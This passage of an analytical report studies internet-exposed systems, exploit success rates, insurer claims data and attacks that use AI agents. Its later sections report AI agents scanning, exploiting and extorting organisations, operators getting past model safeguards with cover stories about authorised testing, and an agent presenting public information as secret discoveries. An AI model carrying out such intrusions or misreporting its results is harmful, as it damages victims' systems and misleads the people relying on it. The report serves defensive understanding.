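| WordPress sites with outdated PHP | About 222,000 of 316,500 checked, June 2026 | Unclear, but probably often on shared hosting |
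| Addresses running AI-related tools | 267,915, July 2026 | A mixture of companies and individuals |
| Hosts running industrial control services | About 134,000, early 2026 | Consumer and mobile networks |

FTP, the File Transfer Protocol, dates from 1971 and in its basic form sends passwords and files unencrypted. Censys' *FTP Exposure Brief* (2026) reports that the number of hosts running it fell by about 40% in two years, from over 10.1 million. FTP's share of all the hosts Censys saw fell less steeply, from 3.80% to 2.72%, because the total number of hosts also fell, by 16%.

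Most of the remaining FTP servers appear to be platform defaults. The two most common FTP programs, which account for about 2.8 million services, are the standard options in cPanel, a popular control panel for rented web servers. Six hosting and broadband companies hold about 1.2 million hosts, a fifth of the total. About 20,000 services belong to software for running Minecraft servers. A company that checks only the usual FTP ports would miss the roughly 5% of services on other ports.

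Few of these hosts are likely to provide a direct way into an office network, but some hold data their owners would not want strangers to see. An earlier study, *FTP: The Forgotten Cloud*, collected file listings from more than a million servers that allowed anonymous logins. Nearly 5% of them, or about 50,000 servers, exposed at least one sensitive file, such as a password database or a private key.

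Owners can also misread their own settings. A new installation of Microsoft's FTP server has a setting that appears to require encryption, but encryption can't work until an administrator adds a certificate. Until then, the server accepts unencrypted passwords. Censys found more than 150,000 services in this state.

WordPress is a program for building websites, and it runs on PHP. The owner of a WordPress site probably knows about the site but may overlook its PHP version. Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* (2026) reports that over 70% of sites had outdated PHP, but Censys could read both the WordPress and PHP versions on only about 316,500 of 59 million sites, or roughly 0.5%. Hiding version numbers is a common precaution, so the sites that reveal them may be worse maintained than the rest. Some may also have backported fixes that the version number doesn't show.

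The 59 million sites share about 1 million IP addresses, which suggests that many are on shared hosting. A small firm on shared hosting may depend on the hosting company to offer a newer PHP version. An attacker who broke into the site could deface it or expose customer data, but wouldn't usually gain access to the firm's office network.

### AI tools and the passwords they hold

The number of addresses exposing AI-related tools grew by 63%, from 164,088 in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026. These figures come from the final report that Censys released in October. They replace the roughly 183,000 and 294,000 in its July preview, which showed nearly the same growth rate.

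n8n, which automates tasks by connecting programs to one another and to AI models, accounts for 113,926 of the addresses. It stores the credentials for the services it connects, so an intruder on one n8n server could gain access to a company's email, files and databases. Censys could read the version on 89% of the n8n servers, and 76% of those had a version affected by at least one recent critical flaw. The median server was 103 releases behind, which sounds extreme but amounts to only about four months.

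Sabin (2026) cautions in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* that the count doesn't show whether the servers are exploitable. Some of the flaws require particular settings, but excluding those flaws barely changes the 76%. The labels still depend on version numbers, and nobody has published an independent test of these labels like the one Huang and colleagues ran on Shodan's.

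New tools can spread too fast for an annual inventory to record. The AI agent OpenClaw first shipped with a control panel on 5 January 2026, and Censys saw two exposed panels six days later. By 7 April there were 85,478. The October report puts the number at just over 54,000, which suggests that many owners had closed their panels or abandoned the tool by summer.

Of the four counts, this one is probably the most relevant to company perimeters, because the tools store logins to business systems. But individuals also run n8n and OpenClaw at home or on rented servers, and the totals don't separate them from companies. Censys's statement that many organisations may not know about these tools is plausible, but it is not a measurement.

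### Industrial equipment with no known owner

The number of exposed hosts running industrial control systems, which operate equipment such as pumps and valves, grew by only about 4%, from 129,000 in 2024 to 134,000 in early 2026. These totals depend heavily on the method. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025), from the Alan Turing Institute in the UK, found nearly 70,000 devices. In August 2026, Censys removed from its count hosts that were probably not real industrial devices.

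About 94,000 of the 134,000 exposed industrial hosts (70%) are on consumer and mobile networks. Many are in pump houses, substations and other unstaffed sites where a cellular modem may be the only practical connection. Verizon's mobile network has 10% of the exposed industrial hosts and 27.5% of the exposed operator screens. The registration records name Verizon, which has no authority over how a customer configures a pump controller. Verizon presumably knows who pays for the connection and could pass on a warning, but that may be the contractor who installed the modem.

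Warnings can work when researchers can identify the operators. After Censys found the exposed US water-system screens in 2024, officials and utilities took nearly all of them off the internet. *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* (Cheek, 2026) reports that in late July 2026, attackers targeted equipment at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota and briefly shut down Braham's well and treatment plant. CISA said attackers in the wider campaign had got into exposed controllers and changed the passwords to lock operators out.

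Missing ownership records hinder the people sending warnings more than they hinder an attacker willing to attack any exposed controller, who doesn't need to know whose it is. An attacker targeting Fennick specifically has to work out which machines belong to it, using the same incomplete clues as a researcher.

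## How often does exposure lead to a break-in?

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, the web programming language, released fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in. *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reported over 22.6 million potentially affected instances. The two main groups of victims reported by the end of November total about 50 machines, all of them firewalls, VPN gateways or the servers that manage them.

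That is roughly one known victim for every 450,000 potentially affected instances. The real rate is probably higher, because some victims won't have noticed the break-in or reported it. Some of the machines that attackers broke into may not be among the 22.6 million, since scans can't always detect that an appliance runs PHP.

### Two successes in 209,000 attempts

GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) records 414 attacking addresses and 209,276 exploitation attempts on the company's sensors between 21 and 28 October. The earliest related activity came about five hours before the CVE records appeared. Only two attempts succeeded, both from the same address on the morning of 28 October.

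Two in 209,276 is about one in 105,000, but this isn't the chance that a given attempt will work on a vulnerable server. Many of the attempts probably couldn't have worked on any server. Sanabria, a security analyst, wrote in the second week that none of the public exploits seemed to work. The one attacker who had a working exploit needed less than 20 seconds each time.

According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful break-ins on his honeypots by 26 October. He had deliberately made them easy to break into by having a single process handle all requests. By the same date, the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab had seen more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses, 171 of which had gone beyond probing and were sending code. The lab had seen more attackers than GreyNoise would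 two days later, but far fewer attempts.

Early reports of real victims were unreliable too. On 23 October, Unit 42 linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell. Two days later it withdrew the statement because it couldn't confirm how the attackers had got in.

### Why firewalls fell and WordPress sites did not

The two PHP2Shell flaws are in PHP itself, so a website can be vulnerable even if its own code is secure (The Hacker News, *PHP Issues Emergency Patches for Two Critical PHP2Shell RCE Flaws*, 2026). Yet Arghire reported on 30 October that attackers had taken full control of Palo Alto Networks firewalls and had not compromised any WordPress sites.

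The developer Lucas Luitjes examined the public exploits to find out why. In Luitjes (2026), *I want my Wednesday back*, he explains that the best one he found works only if the attacker knows the exact build of PHP and can get several requests in a row to the same worker process. A busy website has many workers, often spread over several machines, and other visitors constantly interrupt the sequence. Luitjes imagines an attacker who tries 50 common builds with each of 1,000 possible numbers of workers, at 10 seconds per attempt:

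50 × 1,000 × 10 seconds = 500,000 seconds ≈ 5.8 days

Interruptions would force the attacker to repeat many of these attempts, and the traffic would probably overload the site and alert its owner. Luitjes says he is not an exploit developer, but Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, also called the flaws harder to exploit than expected. By 22 October Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked (Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Some hosting companies had also acted quickly. WordPress.com announced on the day of the release that the sites it hosts were already protected (Stewart (2026), in *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*).

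Attacking a firewall involves much less guesswork because appliances of the same model and version run the same software, so an attacker can perfect an exploit on one and reuse it on the others. A management page also has few users, so little other traffic interferes with the exploit. This is an inference from Luitjes's account of the exploit, but it fits what happened.

On 22 October, Palo Alto also had no patch yet for the flaws, which affected every version of its firewall software, according to Zorz (2026) in *What the PHP2Shell vulnerability means for Fortinet, Cisco and Palo Alto customers*. The attacks began the next day. The Israeli security company Dream found that a suspected Chinese group had taken over 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, including three in an environment affiliated with the US government. Jones (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls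 compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*, identifies the servers as Palo Alto firewalls and management servers.

PHP2Shell alone would have given the attackers only limited rights on these machines. A second flaw, in the Linux kernel, gave them full control. They then targeted Active Directory, which stores user accounts on Windows networks, and extracted credentials.

Palo Alto Networks said it had seen attacks on firewall management interfaces open to the internet, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026). A firewall needed no unusual setting to be vulnerable, but an attacker had to be able to reach its management interface, which many owners could have prevented. A count of all Palo Alto firewalls online would therefore have greatly overstated the number at risk.

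The low success rate in October partly reflects which exploits attackers had that week. WordPress sites are not generally hard to break into. In July 2026, attackers were mass-exploiting two flaws in WordPress itself (Constantin, 2026, *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress vulnerabilities*), and another campaign planted backdoors on thousands of WordPress sites (eSecurity Planet, *WP-SHELLSTORM Exposed*). The sites may not have stayed safe from PHP2Shell either. The head of the security company Trail of Bits said that his firm had an exploit that worked reliably on ordinary production servers, but the firm kept it private.

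### Why organisations published different counts

The 22.6 million figure was one of several circulating totals, which differed enough that Censys published an explanation, *Censys takes census of the Internet like no one else* (Lake, 2026). As with other software, backported fixes and the scan date affect any total.

For PHP, the choice of unit also makes a large difference. Suppose a hosting company has a machine with one address and two web services that together host 300 websites. A scanner could count one address, two services or 300 sites.

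Old and hidden PHP versions also complicate the count. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* classifies services by the PHP version they report and lets users include or exclude services that hide their version. PHP's developers fixed versions 8.2 to 8.5 but released nothing for 8.1 and older, so a count of servers that still need the October update can leave out servers running those older versions, which will never get an update.

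### November: the Check Point gateways

On 30 October attackers began breaking into Check Point VPN gateways through the login page for remote staff, not a management page. Industrial Cyber Brief's *From VPN portal to wiped hypervisor* (2026) reports that Check Point had released a fix for PHP2Shell on 23 October and that none of the compromised gateways had it installed. Check Point put the number of compromised gateways at "a couple of dozen".

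As with the Palo Alto firewalls, the attackers needed a second flaw to gain full control. That flaw had no fix until 12 November, when Check Point also disclosed the attacks. By then the attackers had installed web shells and backdoors, mapped internal networks and, in at least one case, wiped files on a machine that hosted virtual machines. IntelFusions' *Check Point gateway hack ends in wiper attacks on Israel* (2026) reports that only the first wave, against Israeli organisations, was destructive. A second wave on 2 November reached several countries and industries but destroyed nothing, and it is unclear what the attackers did with that access.

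Check Point also found hundreds of crashes in the login page's worker processes, a sign of repeated attempts. So the exploit may still have been unreliable, but an attacker who can retry doesn't need a reliable one. If an attempt has a 1% chance of working and each is independent, the chance that at least one of 300 works is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The success rate per attempt can therefore be tiny even when the risk to a device that an attacker has chosen is high. We can't convert GreyNoise's two successes in 209,276 attempts into the probability of a break-in at Fennick's gateway without knowing how many attempts a capable attacker would make against it.

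TheDropTimes' *CISA Lists Check Point Root Flaw Exploited in PHP2Shell Attacks* (2026) warns that patching doesn't rule out an earlier break-in. One of the backdoors can survive in backups.

### OpenEMR: few attackers, many successes

OpenEMR is a free program that doctors' practices use to keep patient records. More than 100 CVEs for it appeared in November 2026, many issued by the security company VulnCheck. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes what happened when VulnCheck put vulnerable copies online in seven countries as decoys.

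The first attacks came on 9 November, the day after VulnCheck issued the first batch of CVEs, and attackers were exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours. VulnCheck reports more than 1,000 attacks from 12 addresses over 23 days. Its detailed breakdown covers 1,053 attacks between 9 and 27 November, including 637 in a burst on 17 November.

| | PHP2Shell, GreyNoise's sensors | OpenEMR, VulnCheck's decoys |
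|---|---|---|
| Attacks recorded | 209,276 | 1,053 |
| Attacking addresses | 414 | 12 |
| Attacks per address | About 505 | About 88 |
| First activity | Five hours before the CVE records | A day after the first CVEs |
| Result | Two successes, one attacker | Stolen database passwords, web shells and a backdoor |

The kind of flaw probably explains most of the difference. PHP2Shell corrupts a server's memory, so the outcome depends on the exact build and on what else the server is doing. The OpenEMR flaw that drew 56% of the attacks lets an intruder insert instructions into database queries, and most of the others let an intruder read or write files. Exploits for flaws like these tend to work the same way every time. One attacker stole the database password, planted a test file and checked that it had worked within four minutes.

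VulnCheck's decoys show what can happen when attackers find a vulnerable OpenEMR server, but not how many clinics attackers broke into. The decoys were vulnerable by design, and at least one of the flaws works only for someone who is already logged in. A well-protected clinic might have kept attackers from logging in. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest in such attacks, because it sells early warning of them. Still, its decoys recorded real break-ins. None of the OpenEMR flaws was in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities when Baines wrote, so a clinic that used the catalogue to decide what to patch first would have had no warning from it.

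### Forecasting breaches from outside

PHP2Shell and OpenEMR show what happened after particular flaws became public. Researchers have also asked, more broadly, whether an outsider can predict which organisations will have a break-in.

In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015) used 258 measurements that anyone could make from outside an organisation to predict whether it would have a security incident. Some were signs of poor management, such as misconfigured domain name servers and untrusted encryption certificates. Others were records of spam, phishing and scanning that came from the organisation's own addresses. The researchers trained a statistical model on part of a set of more than 1,000 publicly reported incidents from 2013 and 2014 and tested it on the rest. The model flagged 90% of the organisations that went on to have a reported incident, and wrongly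 flagged 10% of those that did not.

Even with these rates, most of the organisations the model flags would not have an incident if incidents are rare. If 1% of 10,000 organisations have a reported incident next year, the model would flag 90 of those 100, but also 990 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged organisations, about 8%, would have an incident. The model could still help an insurer set prices, because the flagged group is eight times as risky as the average, but it would be a poor basis for telling any one company that a break-in is coming.

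The study is now mainly of historical interest. Its measurements did not include exposed remote desktops or unpatched VPN gateways, and it predates the years in which ransomware groups came to favour edge appliances for gaining access. Some of the signals it used to predict break-ins may also have been caused by them. If a company's computers are sending spam, for example, someone may already control them.

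Later work found similar patterns with more data. *Risky Business*, the 2019 study that used Bitsight's map of organisations' addresses, compared outside measurements with botnet infections. Organisations with misconfigured encryption, publicly reachable insecure protocols or peer-to-peer file sharing tended to have more infections. In 2022 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared Bitsight's ratings with its own records of security incidents and found that 14 of Bitsight's measures, including how quickly an organisation patches, were correlated with incidents. Bitsight sells these ratings and used the result to promote them. A statistically significant correlation can also be too weak to be of much use in judging a single firm.

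### What insurers see

Unlike most researchers, cyber insurers have a record of who made a claim. Many also scan their customers from outside, so they can compare claims among firms with and without a given device.

Coalition, a US insurer, reported in its *2024 Cyber Claims Report* that businesses with an internet-exposed Cisco ASA firewall were nearly five times as likely to make a claim in 2023 as those without one. Businesses with an exposed Fortinet device were about twice as likely to make a claim. At-Bay, a competitor, reported in 2025 that businesses running their own VPN appliance were almost four times as likely to suffer a ransomware attack as those with a cloud-based VPN or no VPN that At-Bay could detect.

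Even when firms with a device are several times more likely to make a claim, most of them can still go a year without one. If 1.5% of firms without the device make a claim in a year, a fivefold risk would mean that 7.5% of firms with it do, so more than nine in ten would not. Claims are also an imperfect measure of break-ins, because they include fraud by email and leave out intrusions that nobody noticed or that cost less than the policy's excess.

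Coalition's *Cyber Threat Index 2025* attributes 58% of the insurer's customers' ransomware claims in 2024 to a compromised perimeter appliance, such as a VPN gateway or firewall, and 18% to remote desktop software. These are shares of claims, so an exposed remote desktop could still be riskier than a gateway if, for example, ten times as many customers have gateways.

Coalition and At-Bay both sell security services alongside insurance, and both benefit if customers believe outside scans reveal risk. But an insurer also loses money if it misjudges which firms will file claims, so it has a reason to get the comparison right for its own use. The published comparisons leave out much of the information needed to check them, such as how the two groups differ in size and industry.

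### Cause or symptom

Exposure might lead to break-ins, or it might just be more common at firms with weak security. An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Of 10,000 firms, 2,000 have poor security and 8,000 have good security. Half of the poorly secured firms expose RDP, compared with 5% of the well-secured ones. Each year attackers break into 5% of the poorly secured firms and 1% of the others, always by email rather than RDP.

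| | Firms | Break-ins | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDP exposed | 1,400 | 54 | 3.9% |
| RDP not exposed | 8,600 | 126 | 1.5% |

The firms with exposed RDP have more than two and a half times the break-in rate of the other firms, but RDP caused none of the break-ins, so closing it would not prevent any. An insurer could still use RDP exposure to set premiums.

Differences in company size can also mislead. A firm with no detectable VPN may be a shop with two laptops, which has fewer ways in and less for a ransomware group to encrypt. Comparing it with a manufacturer that has its own VPN gateway would make the gateway look dangerous even if it were perfectly secure.

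Some evidence suggests that weak security leads to both exposure and break-ins. Ransomware groups rarely get in through an untrusted certificate or regular file sharing, yet both helped identify troubled organisations. Other evidence suggests that exposure itself leads to break-ins. Investigators traced the Palo Alto and Check Point break-ins to specific publicly reachable pages, and according to Check Point, every compromised gateway was missing the same fix. Poor security in general can't explain why attackers entered through that flaw. Coalition found that most ransomware claims began at an edge appliance, which supports the same conclusion across many more firms.

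Even when investigators know which route an attacker used, they can't tell how many break-ins a firm would avoid by closing it, since some attackers would try a deceptive email instead. If Fennick closed its remote desktop, attackers scanning the internet for any open one would probably no longer target it, but an attacker who wanted Fennick in particular would still have other options.

Insurers could measure this better than anyone. They already warn customers about exposed services, but comparing customers who respond with those who don't wouldn't isolate the effect of exposure, because the firms that respond are likely to be more careful in other ways. If an insurer had more warnings than it could send in a week and sent them in random order, it could compare break-ins at firms warned early with break-ins at firms still waiting.

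## How have attackers used AI agents against exposed systems?

Since August 2025, AI companies, cloud providers and governments have described real intrusions in which AI agents did part of the work. People generally still chose the targets, and the agents mostly got in by old methods, such as guessing passwords, using stolen ones, or exploiting well-known types of flaws in web applications.

### Anthropic's reports of 2025

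Anthropic's August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report* describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to extort at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent scanned thousands of VPN gateways for vulnerable ones, collected passwords inside the victims' networks, helped decide which data to steal and drafted the ransom demands, some of which exceeded $500,000. The criminal gave it a file of preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. The report suggests that VPN gateways were a main way in, but Anthropic doesn't say how many victims had an unpatched flaw and how many had a weak or stolen password.

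In November 2025 Anthropic described a more automated operation in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. The agent mapped each target's exposed services, looked for flaws, wrote and tested code to exploit them, and used the passwords it found to get into other systems. People chose the targets, built the software that directed the agent, and approved the main transitions, such as the move from scanning to exploitation.

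Anthropic estimated that the agent carried out 80 to 90% of the activity, but people made some of the most important decisions. The agent's mistakes also slowed the attackers down. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so a person had to check its results.

### The FortiGate campaign, early 2026

Amazon reported many more break-ins in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). Between 11 January and 18 February, Russian-speaking criminals got into more than 600 Fortinet FortiGate firewalls, about 15 a day, in over 55 countries.

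The attackers scanned for firewall management pages open to the internet and tried common passwords on accounts without multi-factor authentication. Amazon saw no sign that they had exploited a flaw in the firewalls' software. Each firewall they entered gave them its configuration file, which could contain VPN users' passwords and a description of the internal network.

The attackers used commercial AI services to write scripts and plan their attacks, so the AI acted more as an assistant than as an independent agent. Amazon judged the attackers' own skills to be limited. When they tried to exploit software flaws inside a network, they mostly failed because the machines were patched, and they tended to abandon well-defended victims for easier ones.

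Attackers can guess passwords in bulk without AI, as the 2 million failed logins on the Sophos decoy showed. AI probably helped more with the next stage, by letting people with little expertise use hundreds of stolen configurations in a few weeks.

### What ARTEX does

ARTEX is an open-source program for penetration testing, which means authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), published on 13 November, gives the fullest official account of its misuse. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX in July 2026, and attackers had adopted it by August. The developer removed it from GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remain available.

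An operator gives ARTEX a goal in ordinary language, and several AI agents then run security tools, read the results and choose the next step. ARTEX doesn't include a language model, so the operator connects one from an outside provider. DeepSeek's Flash family was the most common choice on the attackers' copies that analysts examined. These models are cheap and showed no observable guardrails when operators described the work as a penetration test.

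An attacker can run the agents for even less than that. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that Amazon found groups using ARTEX to steal login keys for AI services. The groups used the stolen keys to pay for the models that searched for more keys.

### How ARTEX users got in

The FBI lists 15 ways in which attackers using ARTEX gained initial access. Sorted by type, they look like this:

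| Route | Entries in the FBI's list | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in public web applications | 10 | An application returns data without requiring a login |
| Passwords and other login details | 3 | Weak administrator passwords, stolen VPN configurations |
| Trust between organisations | 2 | A supplier's account can sign in to its customer's systems |

The list gives the kinds of entry, not the number of incidents involving each, so the ten application flaws together could account for fewer break-ins than stolen VPN configurations alone.

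None of the 15 entries includes a CVE. Many of the application flaws are of a kind that programmers introduce when writing in-house software, which usually has no CVE record. A scanning service could record that Fennick's order form is online and which web server it runs on, but it would not normally discover that the form lets one customer read another's orders. An agent might find this by working through the form as a tester would.

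The FBI says ARTEX "excels" at finding weaknesses in peripheral systems, which get less security attention than an organisation's main applications. The FBI's examples include supplier portals, the servers behind mobile apps, staff applications and old services. Forgotten machines such as Fennick's test server also fit this description.

A simple calculation shows why such systems might suit an agent. Suppose a large company has 40 minor applications, each with an independent 5% chance of containing a usable flaw. An attacker with time to examine only five of them has a 23% chance of finding at least one flaw, while an agent that examines all 40 has an 87% chance:

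1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

In this example, the agent examines more applications than the person but is no better at examining any one of them. The FBI doesn't publish a comparison with human attackers, so its claim that ARTEX excels is based on the cases investigators have seen.

Once inside, the agents have not always succeeded. The FBI describes cases where security software on the machines blocked their attempts to move from the first machine to domain controllers, the servers that manage accounts on a Windows network. The agents also generate a lot of suspicious traffic, which defenders can detect if they react in time.

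### ConnectWise and the 2,250 tenants

The best-known ARTEX campaign involved ConnectWise, which makes software that IT firms use to manage their customers' systems. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes it to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. The attackers took control of the identities that ConnectWise's cloud applications use to sign in to customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. This let them pose as a service each customer already trusted.

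The FBI first said that the compromise had "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants". A tenant is one organisation's separate area in Microsoft's cloud. The FBI's later wording, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) on 19 November, refers to attempted sign-ins. The correction matters because an attempt takes almost no effort. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) gives Microsoft's figure of 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. At that rate, the attackers could have tried each of the 2,250 tenants once in about 47 seconds.

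Microsoft said that most of the group's targeting failed, but that the group gained lasting privileged access to cloud systems at "many organizations" (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*). Microsoft has not said how many attempts worked.

In several attacks, Storm-0940 went from first targeting an organisation to privileged access, roughly an administrator's powers, in under three hours. The FBI repeats this figure and cites the same source as for the 2,250 tenants, so it appears to be Microsoft's finding rather than independent confirmation. The figure also comes from the fastest cases. An attacker who starts with a trusted supplier's identity has already done the hardest part of getting in, so three hours may be a poor guide to how long an agent starting with only a company's name would need.

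It is hard to tell from outside which parts of an attack were carried out by people, agents or ordinary scripts. The security company Huntress compared Microsoft's account with its own monitoring data. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* describes scripted tools steered by a human operator, which the company considers consistent with Microsoft's conclusion. A script can make 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute without a language model. A model would be more useful for choosing what to do after a sign-in succeeded.

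According to IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026), Storm-0940's usual methods, besides going through suppliers, are exploiting internet-facing applications and password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. The group had been active since 2021, so it already knew how to break in before it adopted ARTEX.

### Other ARTEX campaigns

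Criminals also used ARTEX against financial institutions in South Korea and stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people, according to the FBI.

CrowdStrike, another security company, linked the tool to an October campaign by Vapor Panda, a group based in China. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, and planted malware at nine, or less than 5%. The true success rate could be higher, because the attackers may have got into other organisations without leaving malware. Even if most attempts fail, a small group can still break into several organisations when agents do the repetitive work of attacking many targets.

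Investigators occasionally see an attack from the operator's side. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026), by researchers at the cloud security company Wiz, draws on one operator's leaked logs as well as evidence from the victim. It also reports "explosive growth" in successful attacks during November. Wiz sells protection against such attacks, but government agencies also described a rise in the same period.

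### Scanning for the attackers' own tools

Operators give ARTEX instructions and read its results through a web console. Many leave this console open to the internet, so scanning services can count it like any other exposed service.

Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) reports about 4,200 exposed instances of 15 such frameworks on 23 November. On most days, about 70% of the exposed instances ran ARTEX. Nearly half of all instances were in Asia and over a third were in North America.

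Published counts of exposed consoles vary widely, and only the first and last of these are for ARTEX alone:

| Count | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Censys, early November | Over 1,600 | Exposed ARTEX consoles |
| Shadowserver, 23 November | About 4,200 | All 15 frameworks, on one day |
| Crawl data, 1 June to 24 November | 8,427 | Every address where an ARTEX console appeared |

The crawl count, which The Hacker News reported in *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026), is the largest partly because it accumulates addresses over almost six months and counts an operator again after each move to a new address. About 90% of the addresses first appeared after the developer removed ARTEX from GitHub, so the removal did not stop it from spreading.

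The operator of an exposed console may not be an attacker. Companies run these frameworks to test their own systems, and researchers install them to study them. Someone may also have tried one on a rented server and forgotten about it. Some consoles could be honeypots that imitate ARTEX, since decoys of other popular software often appear in scan data.

Daily changes in these counts call for similar caution. Shadowserver's total rose by about 500 between 22 and 23 November, mostly because the count for one framework, PentestCode, tripled to more than 600. PentestCode's increase of about 400 is unlikely to reflect 400 new attackers. One user could have launched hundreds of copies, or a group of existing servers could have become visible to the scan.

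Traffic from a console's address is better evidence. Between 9 and 23 November, Shadowserver's honeypots received traffic from more than 80 addresses that were running one of the frameworks. Dividing 80 by 4,200 gives about 2%, but the share of operators who are malicious could be higher or lower. The honeypots would miss an attacker who sends traffic through a different address or attacks only selected companies. The most careful attackers probably keep their consoles off the public internet, so Shadowserver can't count them at all. Some of the 80 addresses could also belong to researchers scanning the whole internet for harmless reasons.

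### Official warnings, November and December 2026

The UK's NCSC reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining freely available frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, which made attacks faster, more persistent and less expensive. The agency added that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker didn't already have (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

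In these incidents, attackers made automated attempts to exploit an organisation's internet-facing services "in quick succession", according to the NCSC, as quoted in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026). Some attempts caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold.

The US agency CISA reached a similar judgement a week later in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). CISA says it has responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. It found that the frameworks let attackers target more organisations and try more routes into each, but do not change the techniques they use or the vulnerabilities they target. It first advises limiting what is reachable from the internet. It also recommends prompt patching, phishing-resistant logins,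 and giving public-facing appliances access only to the internal systems they need. Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued comparable alerts, according to Otto's *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (2026).

CISA described the incidents as "numerous" but gave no figure. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. CISA's alert also doesn't distinguish failed attempts from break-ins.

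On 5 December the FBI extended its November warning from ARTEX to the whole class of tools. It said attackers had used them since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and law enforcement. The FBI calls the technology "super intelligence". Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that an executive order requires this term in place of "artificial intelligence", so it does not indicate how capable the agents are.

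*FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the behaviour the FBI wants defenders to look for. Agents quickly alter requests that fail, switch immediately to any new credentials they find, and combine several small configuration mistakes to gain administrator rights. The FBI recommends that organisations automate their first response, such as cancelling a stolen login, and have staff review it afterwards. It also published 102 IP addresses linked to the activity, but warned that cloud companies reassign addresses, so blocking an old one might cut off an innocent customer.

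"Not novel" describes the attacks that agencies saw that autumn, not future ones. The NCSC itself later published a post that wrote of *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability*. Old weaknesses can also do more harm when attacks on them become cheaper. If an attack costs $1,000 in labour and succeeds one time in 100, each break-in costs $100,000 on average, more than most small firms are worth to an attacker. If an agent cuts the cost of an attempt to $5 at the same success rate, a break-in costs $500, and Fennick becomes worth attacking even though its defences haven't changed.

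### Visible weaknesses and invisible credentials

A scan of the victims beforehand would have revealed part of the route in most of these campaigns, but seldom all of it:

| Campaign | What a scan could show | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion of 17 organisations, 2025 | Exposed VPN gateways, some with known flaws | Weak or stolen passwords |
| Espionage against about 30 targets, 2025 | Exposed services | Flaws the agent found by testing |
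| FortiGate, 2026 | Management pages open to the internet | Weak passwords and the missing second login check |
| ARTEX, attacks on web applications | That an application is online | Flaws in a company's own code |
| ARTEX, ConnectWise | Nothing on the customer's own machines | Control of a supplier's application identity |

Two-thirds of the routes in the FBI's list are flaws in web applications, so attackers who use them are breaking in rather than logging in. The FBI notice has nonetheless encouraged the view that AI-driven attackers log in instead of breaking in, which Todd uses as the headline of *FBI ARTEX Alert*. ConnectWise and the FortiGate firewalls do fit that view.

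Application flaws make up the largest group among the kinds of route attackers have used. The FortiGate campaign, however, has by far the largest published total of confirmed break-ins, and all of the 600 or more that Amazon described came through passwords. But guessing common passwords naturally produces many similar victims, while a flaw in one company's supplier portal produces one. Attackers who exploit application flaws could be responsible for many more break-ins than the published cases suggest.

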